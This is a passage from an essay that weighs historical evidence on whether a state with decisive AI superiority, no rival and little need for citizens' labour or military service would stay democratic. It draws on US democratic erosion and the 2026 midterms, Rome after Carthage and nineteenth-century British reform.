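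Little and Meng's approach can miss executive aggrandizement, because many of the things that are easy to count concern elections, and a president can weaken Congress and the agencies while elections remain fair. But some facts about presidential power are also fairly objective. Trump issued more executive orders in a little over a year of his second term than in all four years of his first. The Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that laws protecting the heads of independent agencies from dismissal were invalid. Supporters think the ruling returns a constitutional power to an elected president, but at least three quarters of Bright Line Watch's experts considered it a threat to democracy. Forecasters had agreed to track 37 possible signs of erosion in 2025 and 2026, such as mass pardons of the president's associates, and 11 had happened by July.

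There is therefore good evidence that checks on the American president weakened. It is much less certain that they weakened as much as V-Dem's 0.18 decline implies, and a reader who distrusts expert judgment could reasonably put more weight on Freedom House's three-point decline.

### The 2026 midterms as a test

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 tested the part of American democracy that V-Dem had not yet re-rated. In October, the scholars Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way had already written that the United States had "crossed the line into competitive authoritarianism", a system in which the opposition can compete for power but the government tilts the contest in its favour.

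CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), published the day before the vote, described an uneven contest. The Supreme Court had weakened the Voting Rights Act, which allowed more partisan redistricting. The federal government had collected voters' data, run error-prone citizenship checks and tried to restrict postal voting. Rakich's *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere* (2026) found that specialists thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result.

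Frances Lee, a political scientist at Princeton University, was more optimistic. In an article published in September, she predicted that the Republicans would lose seats in the midterms, as the president's party nearly always does, even with redrawn districts. She also expected most losing candidates to accept defeat. She called this "falsifiable optimism" because the results could prove her wrong.

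Sides and Lee (2026), in *What the midterm showed about American democracy*, compared these predictions with what happened. The Republicans lost about as many seats as past midterms would suggest for a president whose approval rating was in the mid-to-upper 30s. The Democrats won the popular vote by the largest margin since the 1970s. Kenworthy (2026), in *The 2026 US Midterms*, puts the Democrats at about 57% of the seats in the House and 55% in the Senate, and turnout at 49%, the highest in a midterm since the 1940s.

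Redrawing the districts even backfired in places. To win more seats, a party has to spread its voters across more districts, which leaves it with smaller majorities in each. Republicans in North Carolina had redrawn their map to win 11 of the state's 14 seats. After the vote, it looked as though the Democrats would hold 10 of them.

Lee's prediction about losers was the boldest, since Trump had suggested he might call bad results rigged. Trump accepted the outcome and congratulated the Democrats, and losing candidates generally conceded. A few days after the vote, Lee noted that the very close races were still undecided and would be a harder test.

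The courts also constrained the administration. Before the election, it tried to prevent early voting, block certain people from voting, prosecute election workers and have some results thrown out. According to Kenworthy, judges ruled against it in all 30 cases, and Republican presidents had appointed many of those judges. State governments, which run American elections, had signalled that they would act against intimidation at the polls, and there was no significant interference with voting on election day.

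Lee's predictions did well, which is better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. But the Republicans lost by so much that the election was a fairly easy test of some of the safeguards. Districts drawn to favor one party matter most when the vote is close, and a president has more reason to dispute a result when a few thousand votes would change it.

### Did democracy recover, or only elections?

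Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former ambassador to Russia, takes the most hopeful view in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (2026). He writes that Trump's autocratic project is "winding down" and that any further attempt to undermine democratic institutions in the next two years will fail. He credits the courts, the press and mass protests, including more than 3,000 rallies in March 2026. Political scientists interviewed by the broadcaster NPR for *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026) were also pleased.

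Others were less reassured. Okafor (2026) argues in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America's Democracy* that American democracy "still remains in the red" despite the Democratic victory. Kenworthy points to the influence of rich donors, partisan districts and unequal representation, which the election did not remove. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to mid-October, rated elections as "under pressure" and gave its worst grade, "serious concern", only to government accountability and freedom of the media. Even Lee warned in an interview after the vote (ECPS, *Prof. Frances E. Lee*, 2026) that Trump's broad use of emergency and tariff powers had exposed weaknesses in the constitution.

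Much of this disagreement comes from asking two different questions, whether voters can remove a government and whether other institutions can restrain it between elections. The midterms were strong evidence that American voters could still defeat the governing party. This makes the harshest descriptions of 2025 less plausible, though it doesn't quite refute Levitsky and Way, since oppositions sometimes win under competitive authoritarianism too. The midterms are much weaker evidence of whether Congress, the agencies and the press can restrain a president, and these were the checks that V-Dem's experts thought had weakened most.

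Congress may recover quickly. A president's own party is often reluctant to investigate him, and from January 2027 the opposition will control both houses and their committees. Part of V-Dem's low score for 2025 may therefore reflect which party held the majority rather than lasting damage to Congress. Party control cannot fully explain the low score, because Trump's party also controlled both houses in 2017 and 2018, when the Liberal Democracy Index was 0.75 and 0.74.

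Other changes will be harder to reverse. The new majorities are well short of the two thirds in each house needed to override a veto, so they can't take back emergency powers on their own while Trump is opposed. The election also leaves *Trump v. Slaughter* in place, so the next president, of whichever party, will be able to dismiss agency heads whom the law used to protect. McFaul's claim that every further attempt to weaken institutions will fail is therefore too strong.

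### Erosion in the presence of a strong rival

Throughout this period, the United States competed with China, a powerful rival, in AI, trade and military strength, and its government relied on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Because both restraints remained in place, losing them cannot have caused the erosion.

This erosion shows that a rich, old democracy can weaken considerably for ordinary domestic reasons, so one that held decisive AI superiority for decades would have many chances to do so. Having a strong rival was not enough to prevent the damage. But we can't tell from one country over nine years, with a rival present the whole time, whether the erosion would have been worse or milder without one.

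The change weakens any argument that assumes the likely winner's character is fixed. In 2016, the United States scored higher than Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and someone who trusted it with lasting dominance could have cited that. By the end of 2025, its score had fallen below all four, with most of the drop in one year. A country's rating during the AI race may therefore be a poor guide to its condition when the race ends.

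It also matters which checks weakened, because governments keep much of their military and intelligence work secret. Voters would depend on congressional investigators and independent oversight bodies to find out how a president was using advanced AI. The 2026 midterms gave Americans a chance to strengthen that oversight 22 months after Trump returned to office. If a government could turn an AI lead into permanent control in less time than that, the next election might come too late to stop it.

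## Do foreign enemies restrain a government or strengthen it?

The recent American decline is a single case, and scholars who have studied other cases disagree about whether foreign enemies strengthen a government or restrain it. Some think that enemies concentrate power in a ruler's hands, so a country with no enemies left could be freer. Others think that enemies force rulers to bargain with the people who fight and pay for wars, so a ruler with no enemies would have less reason to bargain.

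### How enemies concentrate power

The German historian Otto Hintze made the classic case for the more hopeful answer in 1906. Prussia had open borders and strong neighbours, so its rulers built a standing army and a corps of officials to raise money for it, and pushed aside the assemblies that had once approved taxes. England was protected by the sea. *The Place of the Seventeenth Century Revolution in English History* similarly says that Britain needed no army to defend its frontiers while kings on the Continent were becoming absolute rulers. A standing army can repel invaders, but it is even more useful to a king for collecting taxes from his subjects.

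In 1941 the American political scientist Harold Lasswell predicted that constant danger of war would produce "garrison states", in which soldiers and other specialists in violence hold the most power. As Petersen (2003) summarises him in *Lecture 2*, Lasswell expected these specialists to learn civilian management and rule autocratically. They would even out incomes to keep the population united, and put unskilled workers and opponents into compulsory labour. He thought this was probable but not inevitable.

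The United States then fought the Cold War for four decades without becoming a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) credits Americans' distrust of central government and the many points at which Congress and business could block it. Congress rejected universal military training, and private companies, not state arsenals, built most of the weapons. Military spending fell from about 14% of national output in 1953 to about 5% in the late 1970s. A democracy can therefore resist the pressure an enemy creates. But the Americans who resisted controlled things the government needed, such as tax revenue, recruits and factories.

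Researchers have more recently tested the idea with statistics. The political scientist Douglas Gibler argues that threats to a country's own territory matter most. People care intensely about losing land, so they rally behind the leader, and opposition parties do the same. Defending a land border also takes a large army, which the leader can use against protesters in peacetime. Once neighbours settle their borders, these pressures ease and democracy becomes more likely.

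Gibler and Tir (2010) conceded in *Settled Borders and Regime Type* that earlier studies had mostly failed to find that peace leads to democracy. They suspected that those studies had confused the absence of fighting with trust between neighbours, so they looked at countries that had transferred territory peacefully. In *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, Karreth, Tir and Gibler instead asked when democracies fail. They estimated the territorial threat to every democracy that bordered another country from 1946 to 2016. Democracies under high threat broke down at higher rates, even after the analysis allowed for other common causes.

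Two studies cast doubt on the idea that democracy produces settled borders rather than the reverse. Gibler and Owsiak (2018), in *Democracy and the Settlement of International Borders, 1919 to 2001*, found little sign that democracies are better than other governments at settling their borders. Owsiak and Vasquez (2016), in *The Cart and the Horse Redux*, found that almost all pairs of neighbours settled their border before both became democracies.

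This order of events is weaker evidence than it looks. Most countries became democracies late, and a pair of neighbours counts as democratic only once both are, so almost anything that happened in the nineteenth century would have come before that.

These findings also have little bearing on the United States, the most likely winner of the AI race, because they concern threats from neighbours and it has long had no reason to fear an invasion by Canada or Mexico. It already has most of the security that Gibler thinks helps democracy, and overtaking China would add little to it. South Korea or India would have much more of this security to gain.

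### How enemies force rulers to bargain

In 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed that inequality depends partly on the "military participation ratio", the share of the population that a country uses in war. A ruling class that needs most men to fight has to treat them reasonably well, but one that relies on a few expensively equipped specialists can take what it likes from everybody else.

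Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, in *Forged Through Fire*, apply this reasoning to democracy from ancient Athens onwards. As NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy* summarises their main cases, medieval armies relied on heavy cavalry and had little use for peasants, so aristocrats kept their power. Gunpowder weapons required large numbers of infantry, and elites had to concede some rights to get them. War did not have this effect everywhere. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Forged Through Fire*, 2017) quotes Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's description of a "Goldilocks zone" of countries that already had capable administrations and whose wars were horrendous but manageable with full mobilisation.

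*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracy spread and how automation could change that, reports that most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars. It cites the argument that the vote was a more reliable reward for soldiers than money or promises, because a government can break a promise once the war is over, but voters can keep pressing for what they were owed.

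The need for mass armies was itself a product of technology. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are the averages for years in which the countries were at war:

| Century | Size of the armed forces | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
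| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues found no general jump in army size after 1789, though many scholars credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army. The jump came after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. Before then, an army of millions would have eaten all the food nearby and starved. Armies shrank again after 1970, as missiles became accurate enough to do some of the work of infantry. The evidence that railways enlarged armies is stronger than the evidence that missiles shrank them. Expecting a war didn't lead most governments to build more track, but countries that already wanted smaller armies may have bought more missiles for that reason.

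There is also good evidence that ordinary people gained from mass armies, though it is about taxes rather than votes. Scheve and Stasavage's *The Conscription of Wealth* found that mobilising for mass warfare led countries to tax the rich much more heavily. Without a war, neither universal suffrage nor a left-wing government was associated with large increases. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of their later book, gives figures for the First World War. In countries that mobilised, the average top rate of income tax rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In the others, it rose from 10% to 17%.

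The reason for this matters for AI. Scheve and Stasavage think the war made a new argument about fairness persuasive: if the state conscripts young men, it should conscript wealth too. Hemel suspects that ordinary people had more bargaining power because the army needed them to fight and there were too few rich people to fill its ranks. If machines replaced soldiers, an argument about fairness could still persuade people, but ordinary people would lose that bargaining power.

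Neither explanation fits the later history very well. The top American income tax rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% just as more troops were going to Vietnam. In *War, inequality, and taxation* (2020), Dorr and Shin used data on up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

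The link from taxes to democracy is even harder to establish. The Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million people in the Second World War and gave them no say in how it was governed afterwards. Soldiers can bargain only if they can organise and refuse to fight. A government can also try to change what they want. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that rulers who needed mass armies provided more public services and took less for themselves, but also tried to make their populations more alike (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017).

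### Rivalry and the rights of black Americans

War can extend rights within a country that already holds elections. In *The Unsteady March* (1999), Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith argue that black Americans made major progress only when three conditions coincided: a large war that required their participation, an enemy that led politicians to stress American ideals of equality, and a strong protest movement at home. They find this combination in the Revolutionary War, the Civil War, and the years from the Second World War into the Cold War. Much of the progress from the first two periods was lost once these conditions had passed.

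The United States was reluctant to make the bargain during the Second World War. Its military began actively recruiting black soldiers only midway through the war, when it was desperately short of men, according to NYU Law. After the war, politicians increasingly valued black Americans' votes.

Mary Dudziak's *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) describes a different kind of pressure, which came from the competition between Washington and Moscow for the support of newly independent countries in Africa and Asia. Soviet propaganda used American segregation against the United States. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court, in the school segregation case *Brown v. Board of Education*, that racial discrimination was harming American foreign relations. The same rivalry also hurt critics who embarrassed the country abroad, such as the singer Paul Robeson, whose passport the State Department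 took away.

This pressure came from having a rival that other countries might prefer, and it would have worked without a mass army. A government with decisive AI superiority could escape the pressure even if it kept all its soldiers, because it would have much less reason to care what other countries thought.

### Threat and need

The two theories contradict each other less than they seem to, because one is about whether a country faces a serious foreign threat and the other is about whether its government needs most of its people to participate. In the age of mass armies, a greater threat usually increased that need. The table shows threat and need separately, and participation includes work and taxes as well as military service.

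| | Government needs mass participation | Government does not need mass participation |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious foreign threat** | Britain in the First World War | Medieval kingdoms that relied on heavy cavalry |
| **No serious foreign threat** | The United States, 1815–1860 | A state with decisive AI superiority and an automated army and economy |

The First World War had both effects in Britain. The government censored the press, detained people without trial and put off a general election. It also taxed the rich far more heavily, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women.

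Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023), in *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, also found that foreign threats both increased and reduced repression in developing countries between 1980 and 2016. Threats made it easier for leaders to justify abuses such as torture and political imprisonment, which increased repression. But they also led governments to build better tax systems and bureaucracies, which reduced it. A leader who relies on taxes has to defer more to the people who pay them, and a well-funded state can pay and supervise its police properly. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, for instance, Ukraine introduced a war tax and reformed its civil service, and in 2021 it charged the pro-Russian politician Viktor Medvedchuk with treason.

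Both theories predict that power would be concentrated in medieval Europe, and it was. Kings and nobles could cite enemies to justify their power, and they could fight those enemies without the help of most of their subjects.

A country that has no serious enemy but still needs its people should be the best placed to be democratic. After 1815 the United States had weak neighbours and a small army, and by 1860 nearly all white men could vote. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff argue that western states short of labour offered the vote partly to attract settlers. Britain also widened the vote in the nineteenth century, while it was the leading world power. But the United States still held nearly four million people in slavery in 1860. Their labour was needed, but this did not protect them because slaveholders could force them to work.

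A democracy that gained decisive AI superiority might have no strong foreign rival and little need for its citizens' labour, taxes or military service. There is little precedent for this combination. Rome had no equal after it destroyed Carthage, but it still needed soldiers. The United States in the 1990s had a volunteer army and no rival of similar strength, but its government depended on workers and taxpayers. The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf need little from their citizens, but they have dangerous neighbours, and they were not established democracies before they became rich.

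The theories conflict here, and the more pessimistic one seems stronger. A government without enemies would lose its best excuse for taking more power, but if it also stopped depending on people, they would lose ways to stop it. A leader needs an excuse most when he has to persuade others to cooperate, so the excuse matters less once machines can do those people's work. The victor might also still have the secrecy and emergency powers it acquired during its recent race against a dangerous rival.

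### What automation would take away

Von Knebel is similarly pessimistic, arguing that drones would reduce the need for soldiers and AI the need for an educated workforce. Elites would then get little in return for the costs of sharing power, mainly higher taxes and redistribution. They might still provide services to keep the population content, as the Gulf monarchies do, and such regimes could be very stable. Von Knebel allows that citizens might keep some influence over wars if their taxes still funded the fighting.

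Much of *Tearing at the Seams?* is about competition between democracies and dictatorships. Democracies have tended to win their wars, and they may be more innovative, although the evidence on that is mixed. The Soviet Union struggled to process enough information to plan its economy, a problem that AI might solve for future dictators. Even if democracies kept an advantage, it would do little to keep a state with decisive superiority democratic. A democracy that becomes a badly run dictatorship today risks falling behind its rivals, but one that had no rivals could become much less efficient and still be dominant.

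The main evidence against all this is that democracy has survived the gradual disappearance of mass armies over the past half century. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and the number of democracies in the world rose for decades afterwards. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue that democracy quickly disintegrated in the past when elites no longer needed their citizens for defence, but the years since 1973 do not fit that pattern.

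One possible reason is that rights are easier to keep than to win. Elites may have extended the vote because they needed soldiers, but to take it away they would have to defeat people who can now vote, sue and organise. The other possible reason is that governments still needed their citizens for more than fighting. Ferejohn told NYU Law that automated warfare makes ordinary people less important to defending their country, and asked whether they would become no more than consumers and voters. He also recognised that a government could need mass participation for some purpose other than war.

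Since the decline of mass armies, governments have so far still needed their citizens, mostly to produce and pay for things. If advanced AI replaced workers as well as soldiers, it would end governments' dependence on both, perhaps within a few years of each other. Democracy's survival since the 1970s shows that it can outlast the mass army, but it is little evidence about whether democracy would survive if governments no longer needed citizens for production and revenue either.

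### Would a dominant state run out of enemies?

Smaller enemies could still hurt a state with decisive AI superiority. Terrorists attacked the United States in September 2001, less than ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades, so future terrorists could be much more dangerous.

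Governments can also treat people at home as an extension of a foreign enemy. Artabe and colleagues note that American officials began planning internment camps for people of Japanese descent as early as 1936, five years before the war with Japan. A state with no powerful rival would find this harder because it could not plausibly accuse its opponents of working for one, though it might accuse them of terrorism instead.

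Would-be AI developers are a more serious possibility. If a country's dominance rested on its lead in AI, anyone able to build a competing system could threaten it, including foreign laboratories, its own companies and perhaps small groups. To stop them, the government would have to watch who was buying computer chips and what researchers were working on, at home and abroad. Some of this might be justified, since a small group with very powerful AI could do enormous damage. But unlike a war against a foreign army, this effort might never end. As knowledge spreads and hardware gets cheaper, the number of people worth watching would probably grow.

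These enemies might frighten voters less than an army on the border does. Gibler's argument depends on how strongly people feel about their own territory, and a suspicious order of computer chips is unlikely to stir the same feeling. American military spending fell through most of the 1990s, which suggests that a democracy does not always invent a new enemy as soon as it loses one.

But if the government did persuade people that the danger was serious, it would have an enemy without needing a mass army, because AI systems could do most of the monitoring. The victor would then be in the same position as the medieval kingdoms, where both theories predict concentrated power. A lot would depend on who judged how dangerous the would-be developers were. Much of the evidence would be secret, so legislators and judges would have to take the executive's word unless they could examine that evidence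 themselves.

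## Did the Roman Republic decay because it had destroyed Carthage?

The idea that a republic needs enemies to stay free is at least 2,000 years old, and its standard example is Rome. In 146 BC, after three wars over 118 years, the Romans destroyed Carthage, their great rival in north Africa. No state around the Mediterranean could then match them. Thirteen years later, a crowd of senators and their followers beat a reforming politician to death. In 49 BC Julius Caesar marched on Rome with his army, and within a generation an emperor ruled. Many Roman writers blamed the Republic's decay on the victory over Carthage.

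### The ancient argument

The best-known version comes from Sallust's *The War with Jugurtha*. Sallust, who had fought for Caesar and took up history after Caesar's murder, believed that the Senate and the people governed together with moderation before Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, because "fear of the enemy preserved the good morals of the state". Without that fear, in his account, the nobles abused their position and the people abused their liberty. The nobles prevailed because they were better organised. A few men controlled the treasury, the provinces and the military commands, and while soldiers were away fighting, powerful neighbours drove their parents and children off the land. Sallust's earlier *Catiline's War* put the lust for power first and the lust for money second.

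The argument has five steps:

1. A dangerous rival makes the ruling class and the people need each other, so both hold back in their quarrels.
2. The state defeats its rival, and wealth flows in from abroad.
3. Ambitious men have more to gain from public office and less to fear from fighting over it.
4. They form factions, and some of them turn to violence.
5. The violence grows into civil war, and the winner rules alone.

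The Greek historian Polybius was less consistent in *The Histories*. He admired how Rome's two consuls, its Senate and its people could each block the others. A consul at war, for example, needed the Senate to send supplies and the people to ratify any peace he made. Polybius thought that if prosperity made one of the three overbearing once a foreign danger had passed, the other two would check it. But later in the same book, he predicted that a state with "uncontested sovereignty" would grow extravagant, its citizens would compete too fiercely for office, and mob rule would follow. He compared Athens to a ship whose crew obeys the captain in a storm and then wrecks the ship in a calm harbour.

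These passages give opposite answers to whether a constitution can restrain its rulers without a foreign threat. Both could be right if the checks work for a while and then gradually fail. Polybius lived until about 118 BC, so he may have written his prediction after the first political killings.

Romans are supposed to have argued about this before they destroyed Carthage. The senator Cato ended every speech by demanding its destruction, and Scipio Nasica ended his by asking the Senate to spare it. According to Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Elder*, Nasica thought Carthage was too weak to conquer Rome but strong enough to frighten it, and he wanted that fear to restrain the common people. In Plutarch's account, Cato replied that Rome should remove outside threats so it could cure its faults at home. This is an early form of the hopeful view that a country without enemies can be freer. Plutarch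 wrote some 250 years later, after the civil wars, so hindsight may have shaped his account of Nasica's foresight.

### The later history of the idea

Augustine of Hippo took up Nasica's argument in *City of God*, which he began after the Goths sacked Rome in AD 410. Pagans blamed the sack on Christianity. Augustine answered that Nasica had been right to see security as a danger to weak minds, and that Rome had become corrupt long before it became Christian.

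*Fear of Enemies and Collective Action* (Evrigenis, 2008) traces the idea into modern times. Niccolò Machiavelli thought that states lose their sense of purpose as they age, and that a foreign threat is the most effective way to restore it but also the most dangerous. Jean Bodin and Giovanni Botero condemned Machiavelli as immoral, then recommended using foreign enemies to unite a country. Thomas Hobbes found a safer substitute by asking his readers to imagine life without government. In the twentieth century, the German jurist Carl Schmitt made the distinction between friend and enemy the basis of politics, and Hans Morgenthau brought parts of Schmitt's theory to the United States, where they shaped the study of international relations.

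Evrigenis thinks political groups cannot last without fear of an outside threat. Thinkers have long believed something similar, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them learned the idea from Roman historians and were largely reinterpreting the same case.

### Does the chronology fit?

| Year | Event | Years after Carthage fell |
|---|---|---|
| 133 BC | Senators kill Tiberius Gracchus, who was giving public land to the poor | 13 |
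| 107 BC | Gaius Marius recruits soldiers who own no property | 39 |
| 88 BC | Lucius Cornelius Sulla marches on Rome | 58 |
| 49 BC | Caesar marches on Rome | 97 |

Faction came before civil war, as Sallust's theory predicts. (Nasica's own son led the men who killed Gracchus.) But the delays were long enough that many other causes could have contributed.

Roman writers did not agree on when the decline began, either. Livy traced foreign luxury to an army that came home from Asia in 187 BC, and the historian Piso dated the collapse of modesty to 154 BC. *‘Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean’* (Paleo‐Paz, 2023) shows that Sallust changed his mind twice. He first dated the decline to Sulla's return from the East in the 80s BC, then to the fall of Carthage. In his last work, he wrote that the causes of strife were present from the start, and that strife broke out whenever Rome's current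 enemy disappeared.

That last version addresses the objection that Romans had fought each other long before 146 BC. Sallust's earlier example was the conflict between the patricians, Rome's hereditary aristocracy, and the plebeians, the other citizens, after the Etruscan threat had faded. But the plebeians gained their own officials, the tribunes, from that conflict, and eventually the right to become consul. So even if losing an enemy leads to strife, the strife can make a republic fairer.

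The theory is weakest at explaining how Rome responded to the enemies it faced after Carthage. In 105 BC two migrating peoples from the north, the Cimbri and Teutones, destroyed two Roman armies in southern Gaul. Ancient writers put the dead at 80,000. Frightened voters broke the rules to elect Marius consul for five years in a row, so the return of fear gave one man more power. In 88 BC King Mithridates of Pontus organised a massacre of tens of thousands of Romans and Italians in what is now Turkey. The Romans then fought each other over whether Sulla or Marius would command the war, instead of uniting against Mithridates.

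Some modern historians think the story is a stock theme of moralists. Andrew Lintott argued in 1972 that expansion divided Romans economically and politically, but that this discord need not mean their morals had declined. Equitable Growth's *The rise of the Roman Empire was not due to wild dissipative partying*, which quotes him, adds that blaming luxury suited the plutocrats who had broken the republic's norms. Andreas Lotz points to a similar passage in Livy, whose readers evidently found the idea familiar. In it, the legendary king Numa makes peace with Rome's neighbours and then teaches his people to fear the gods, so that they will not become idle without an enemy.

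A better version of the theory, which does not depend on morals, is that having no equal made it safer for Romans to fight each other. In 216 BC, with Hannibal's army in Italy, any Roman general could see that a civil war might destroy Rome. In 88 BC Sulla could take an army meant for Mithridates, use it against his own city, and still go on to win the foreign war. Civil war would be safer still in a state with decisive AI superiority.

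### What modern historians emphasise

Most modern explanations begin with the army. The Senate had no regular system for giving land to retired soldiers, so men without property relied on their generals to get it. Historians now doubt that Marius's recruitment of such men in 107 BC was a sharp break, because Rome had already lowered the property requirement several times and continued to conscript men afterwards. But soldiers did depend on their generals. According to the Greek historian Appian, Sulla's troops feared that if Marius took over the war, he would enlist other men and they would miss the plunder. All but one of Sulla's senior officers refused to march on Rome, but the ordinary soldiers went with him.

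Long commands overseas made this dependence stronger. *Political Cohesion and Fiscal Systems in the Roman Republic* (Tan, 2022) describes how the aristocracy had tried to stop any one man from becoming too powerful by limiting officials to a year in office, making them share it with a colleague, and giving the Senate control of public money. Scipio Africanus, who beat Hannibal, had held command for most of a decade. His success so alarmed other nobles that their first response to victory over Carthage was to tighten the limits on office and drive him into retirement.

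These limits suited short wars in Italy better than campaigns in Spain or Syria. Voters also made exceptions, including one in 147 BC that let Scipio Aemilianus become consul below the legal age so that he could finish the war against Carthage. By 49 BC Caesar had commanded the same army in Gaul for nine years.

Inequality gave politicians an issue to fight over. Conquest brought slaves and money to Italy, and rich Romans used the money to buy land and the slaves to work it. Historians dispute how many small farmers this ruined, and some think population growth did more to create the landless poor. Either way, Tiberius Gracchus found plenty of supporters for his land law.

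Rome's Italian allies supplied at least half of its soldiers but could not vote. They rebelled in 91 BC, and Rome had to offer them citizenship to end the war. That offer led to Sulla's march on Rome. A tribune who wanted to give the new citizens fair voting power needed Marius's help, and in return he had the command against Mithridates transferred from Sulla to Marius.

Erich Gruen's *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974) rejects the idea of a century of decay. It argues that elections, courts and lawmaking still worked much as usual in the 50s BC, and that the civil war destroyed a functioning republic. This is a good reason not to treat every earlier quarrel as a step towards Caesar's rule. But the republic was not in good health, since bribery and gang violence seriously delayed the elections for 53 and 52 BC, and a crowd burned down the Senate house.

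### The tax that Rome stopped collecting

Another, much less famous change came two decades before Carthage fell. For over two centuries, Rome's largest source of public revenue was *tributum*, a tax on citizens' property that paid the infantry. As Tan reconstructs it, each district learned after a campaign how much it owed its soldiers. Rich local landowners paid the soldiers first, then collected the tax from their neighbours. The rate was low, probably under 0.5% of a family's property. But Nathan Rosenstein argues that most of Rome's wars cost more than they brought in, so the Senate depended on this money.

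That gave citizens leverage. According to Livy, the tax began in 406 BC. In 401 BC, during a war with the neighbouring city of Veii, plebeian leaders blocked its collection. Plebeians, who had not held high office for two decades, then won four of the six top commands for the following year. Livy wrote almost 400 years later, so the details are uncertain. If the story is broadly true, it contradicts Sallust's picture of a people united by fear and supports the theory that enemies force rulers to bargain.

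In 167 BC Rome received the treasure of the defeated kingdom of Macedon. With this and a growing income from its provinces, it stopped levying the tax. Tan's earlier study, *Competition Between Public and Private Revenues in Roman Social and Political History*, concludes that untaxed citizens were "effectively disenfranchised" because they could no longer stop aristocrats from enriching themselves at the state's expense. Tan's 2022 article suggests that the Senate could now take a harder line with reformers, and that this may have contributed to the killing of Tiberius Gracchus and, in 121 BC, of his brother Gaius. The landowners who had collected the tax had also lost a public role. About three decades later, men of their class were demanding control of the juries that tried senators.

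This argument also has problems. Roman voters gained the secret ballot between 139 and 107 BC, first in elections and then in trials and lawmaking, which would be surprising if they had just lost their power. The tax collectors had also not used a boycott for about two centuries before 167 BC. The Senate may have avoided provoking one, but a threat that is never carried out leaves little evidence. The end of the tax and the fall of Carthage were only 21 years apart, so the dates don't settle the matter.

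The Senate eventually suffered from the change too. In 43 BC it needed money for armies to fight Mark Antony, so it revived the tax. Cicero complained that the rich were shamelessly undervaluing their property and growing more stubborn every day. By the end of the year Antony and his allies had taken power, and they then collected taxes under threat of confiscation.

### Lost fear or lost dependence?

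The end of the tax is a better explanation for the Senate's refusal to compromise than the end of fear. Once the tax ended, the Senate no longer needed money from the citizens who had paid it. The political effects of the tax in its early years also fit this explanation, but fear returned in 105 and 88 BC without restoring unity.

Neither change explains why the republic ended in one-man rule. Soldiers mattered most to that outcome. Sulla could not have taken the city in 88 BC if his men had refused, as his officers did, but the men followed him because their rewards depended on him. A government's need for human soldiers is therefore a weak safeguard if those soldiers owe more to their commander than to the state. Because Rome always needed soldiers, the Roman case is not evidence of what happens when a leader no longer needs them.

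Rome was also different from a modern democracy. Its most important assembly gave the rich more voting power than the poor, and citizens had to come to the city to vote. A few noble families won most high offices. Modern armies pay regular salaries and pensions, which removes one of the main reasons Roman soldiers followed their generals. We cannot judge from one collapse how likely another is, especially when historians choose among its causes knowing how it ended.

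But the modern statistics on democratic breakdown include no case like Rome. Tan knows of no other electoral government that lasted over four centuries, had more than a million adult male citizens by its end, and collapsed without a foreign defeat. The Republic's age, continued military success, and checks that had worked for generations did not protect it.

The Romans also kept much of their constitution after they had lost control of their rulers. Under Caesar's heir Augustus, the first emperor, the Senate still met and Rome still had two new consuls every year. Augustus claimed to have returned the state to the Senate and people. A modern victor could likewise keep its parliament and elections, so their survival would be poor evidence that voters could still remove the government.

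## Why did Britain widen the vote while it was the leading world power?

Rome became less free after it outgrew its rivals, but nineteenth-century Britain is the main counterexample to the idea that a country without an equal abroad loses its freedom at home. After Britain and its allies defeated Napoleon in 1815, no other navy could match the British one, and by 1860 the country made about half of the world's iron. Yet between 1832 and 1884, Parliament gave the vote to most men and made voting secret.

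But the first years after the victory were repressive. In 1817 Parliament suspended habeas corpus, the protection against imprisonment without trial. In August 1819, during an economic slump, perhaps 60,000 people gathered at St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform. Cavalry charged the crowd on the orders of local magistrates, as LSE's *History of General Elections* recounts. They killed at least 15 people and injured hundreds. The massacre became known as Peterloo, in mockery of the victory at Waterloo. The government thanked the magistrates. Parliament then passed the Six Acts, which banned most political meetings of more than 50 people, let magistrates search homes for weapons and taxed cheap political newspapers.

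Britain had no strong foreign enemy at the time, but ministers remembered the French Revolution and suspected reformers of wanting another. The ban on meetings expired in the mid-1820s. The next great wave of protest began in 1830 and ended in reform.

### Three Reform Acts and the secret ballot

Before 1832, the right to vote differed from place to place. Manchester had no member of Parliament (MP) of its own, while some old boroughs with fewer than a dozen voters elected two. In many of these, a local landowner effectively chose the MPs. Three Reform Acts changed this step by step:

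| Act | Main groups that gained the vote | Voters before | Voters after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class householders in towns | 435,000 | 653,000 |
| 1867 | Working-class householders in towns | 1,056,000 | 1,994,000 |
| 1884 | Working-class householders in the countryside | 3 million | 5 million |

These figures come from the reference article *Reform Acts*. The first two rows cover England and Wales, and the last covers the whole United Kingdom. Between the Acts, the electorate also grew without any change in the law.

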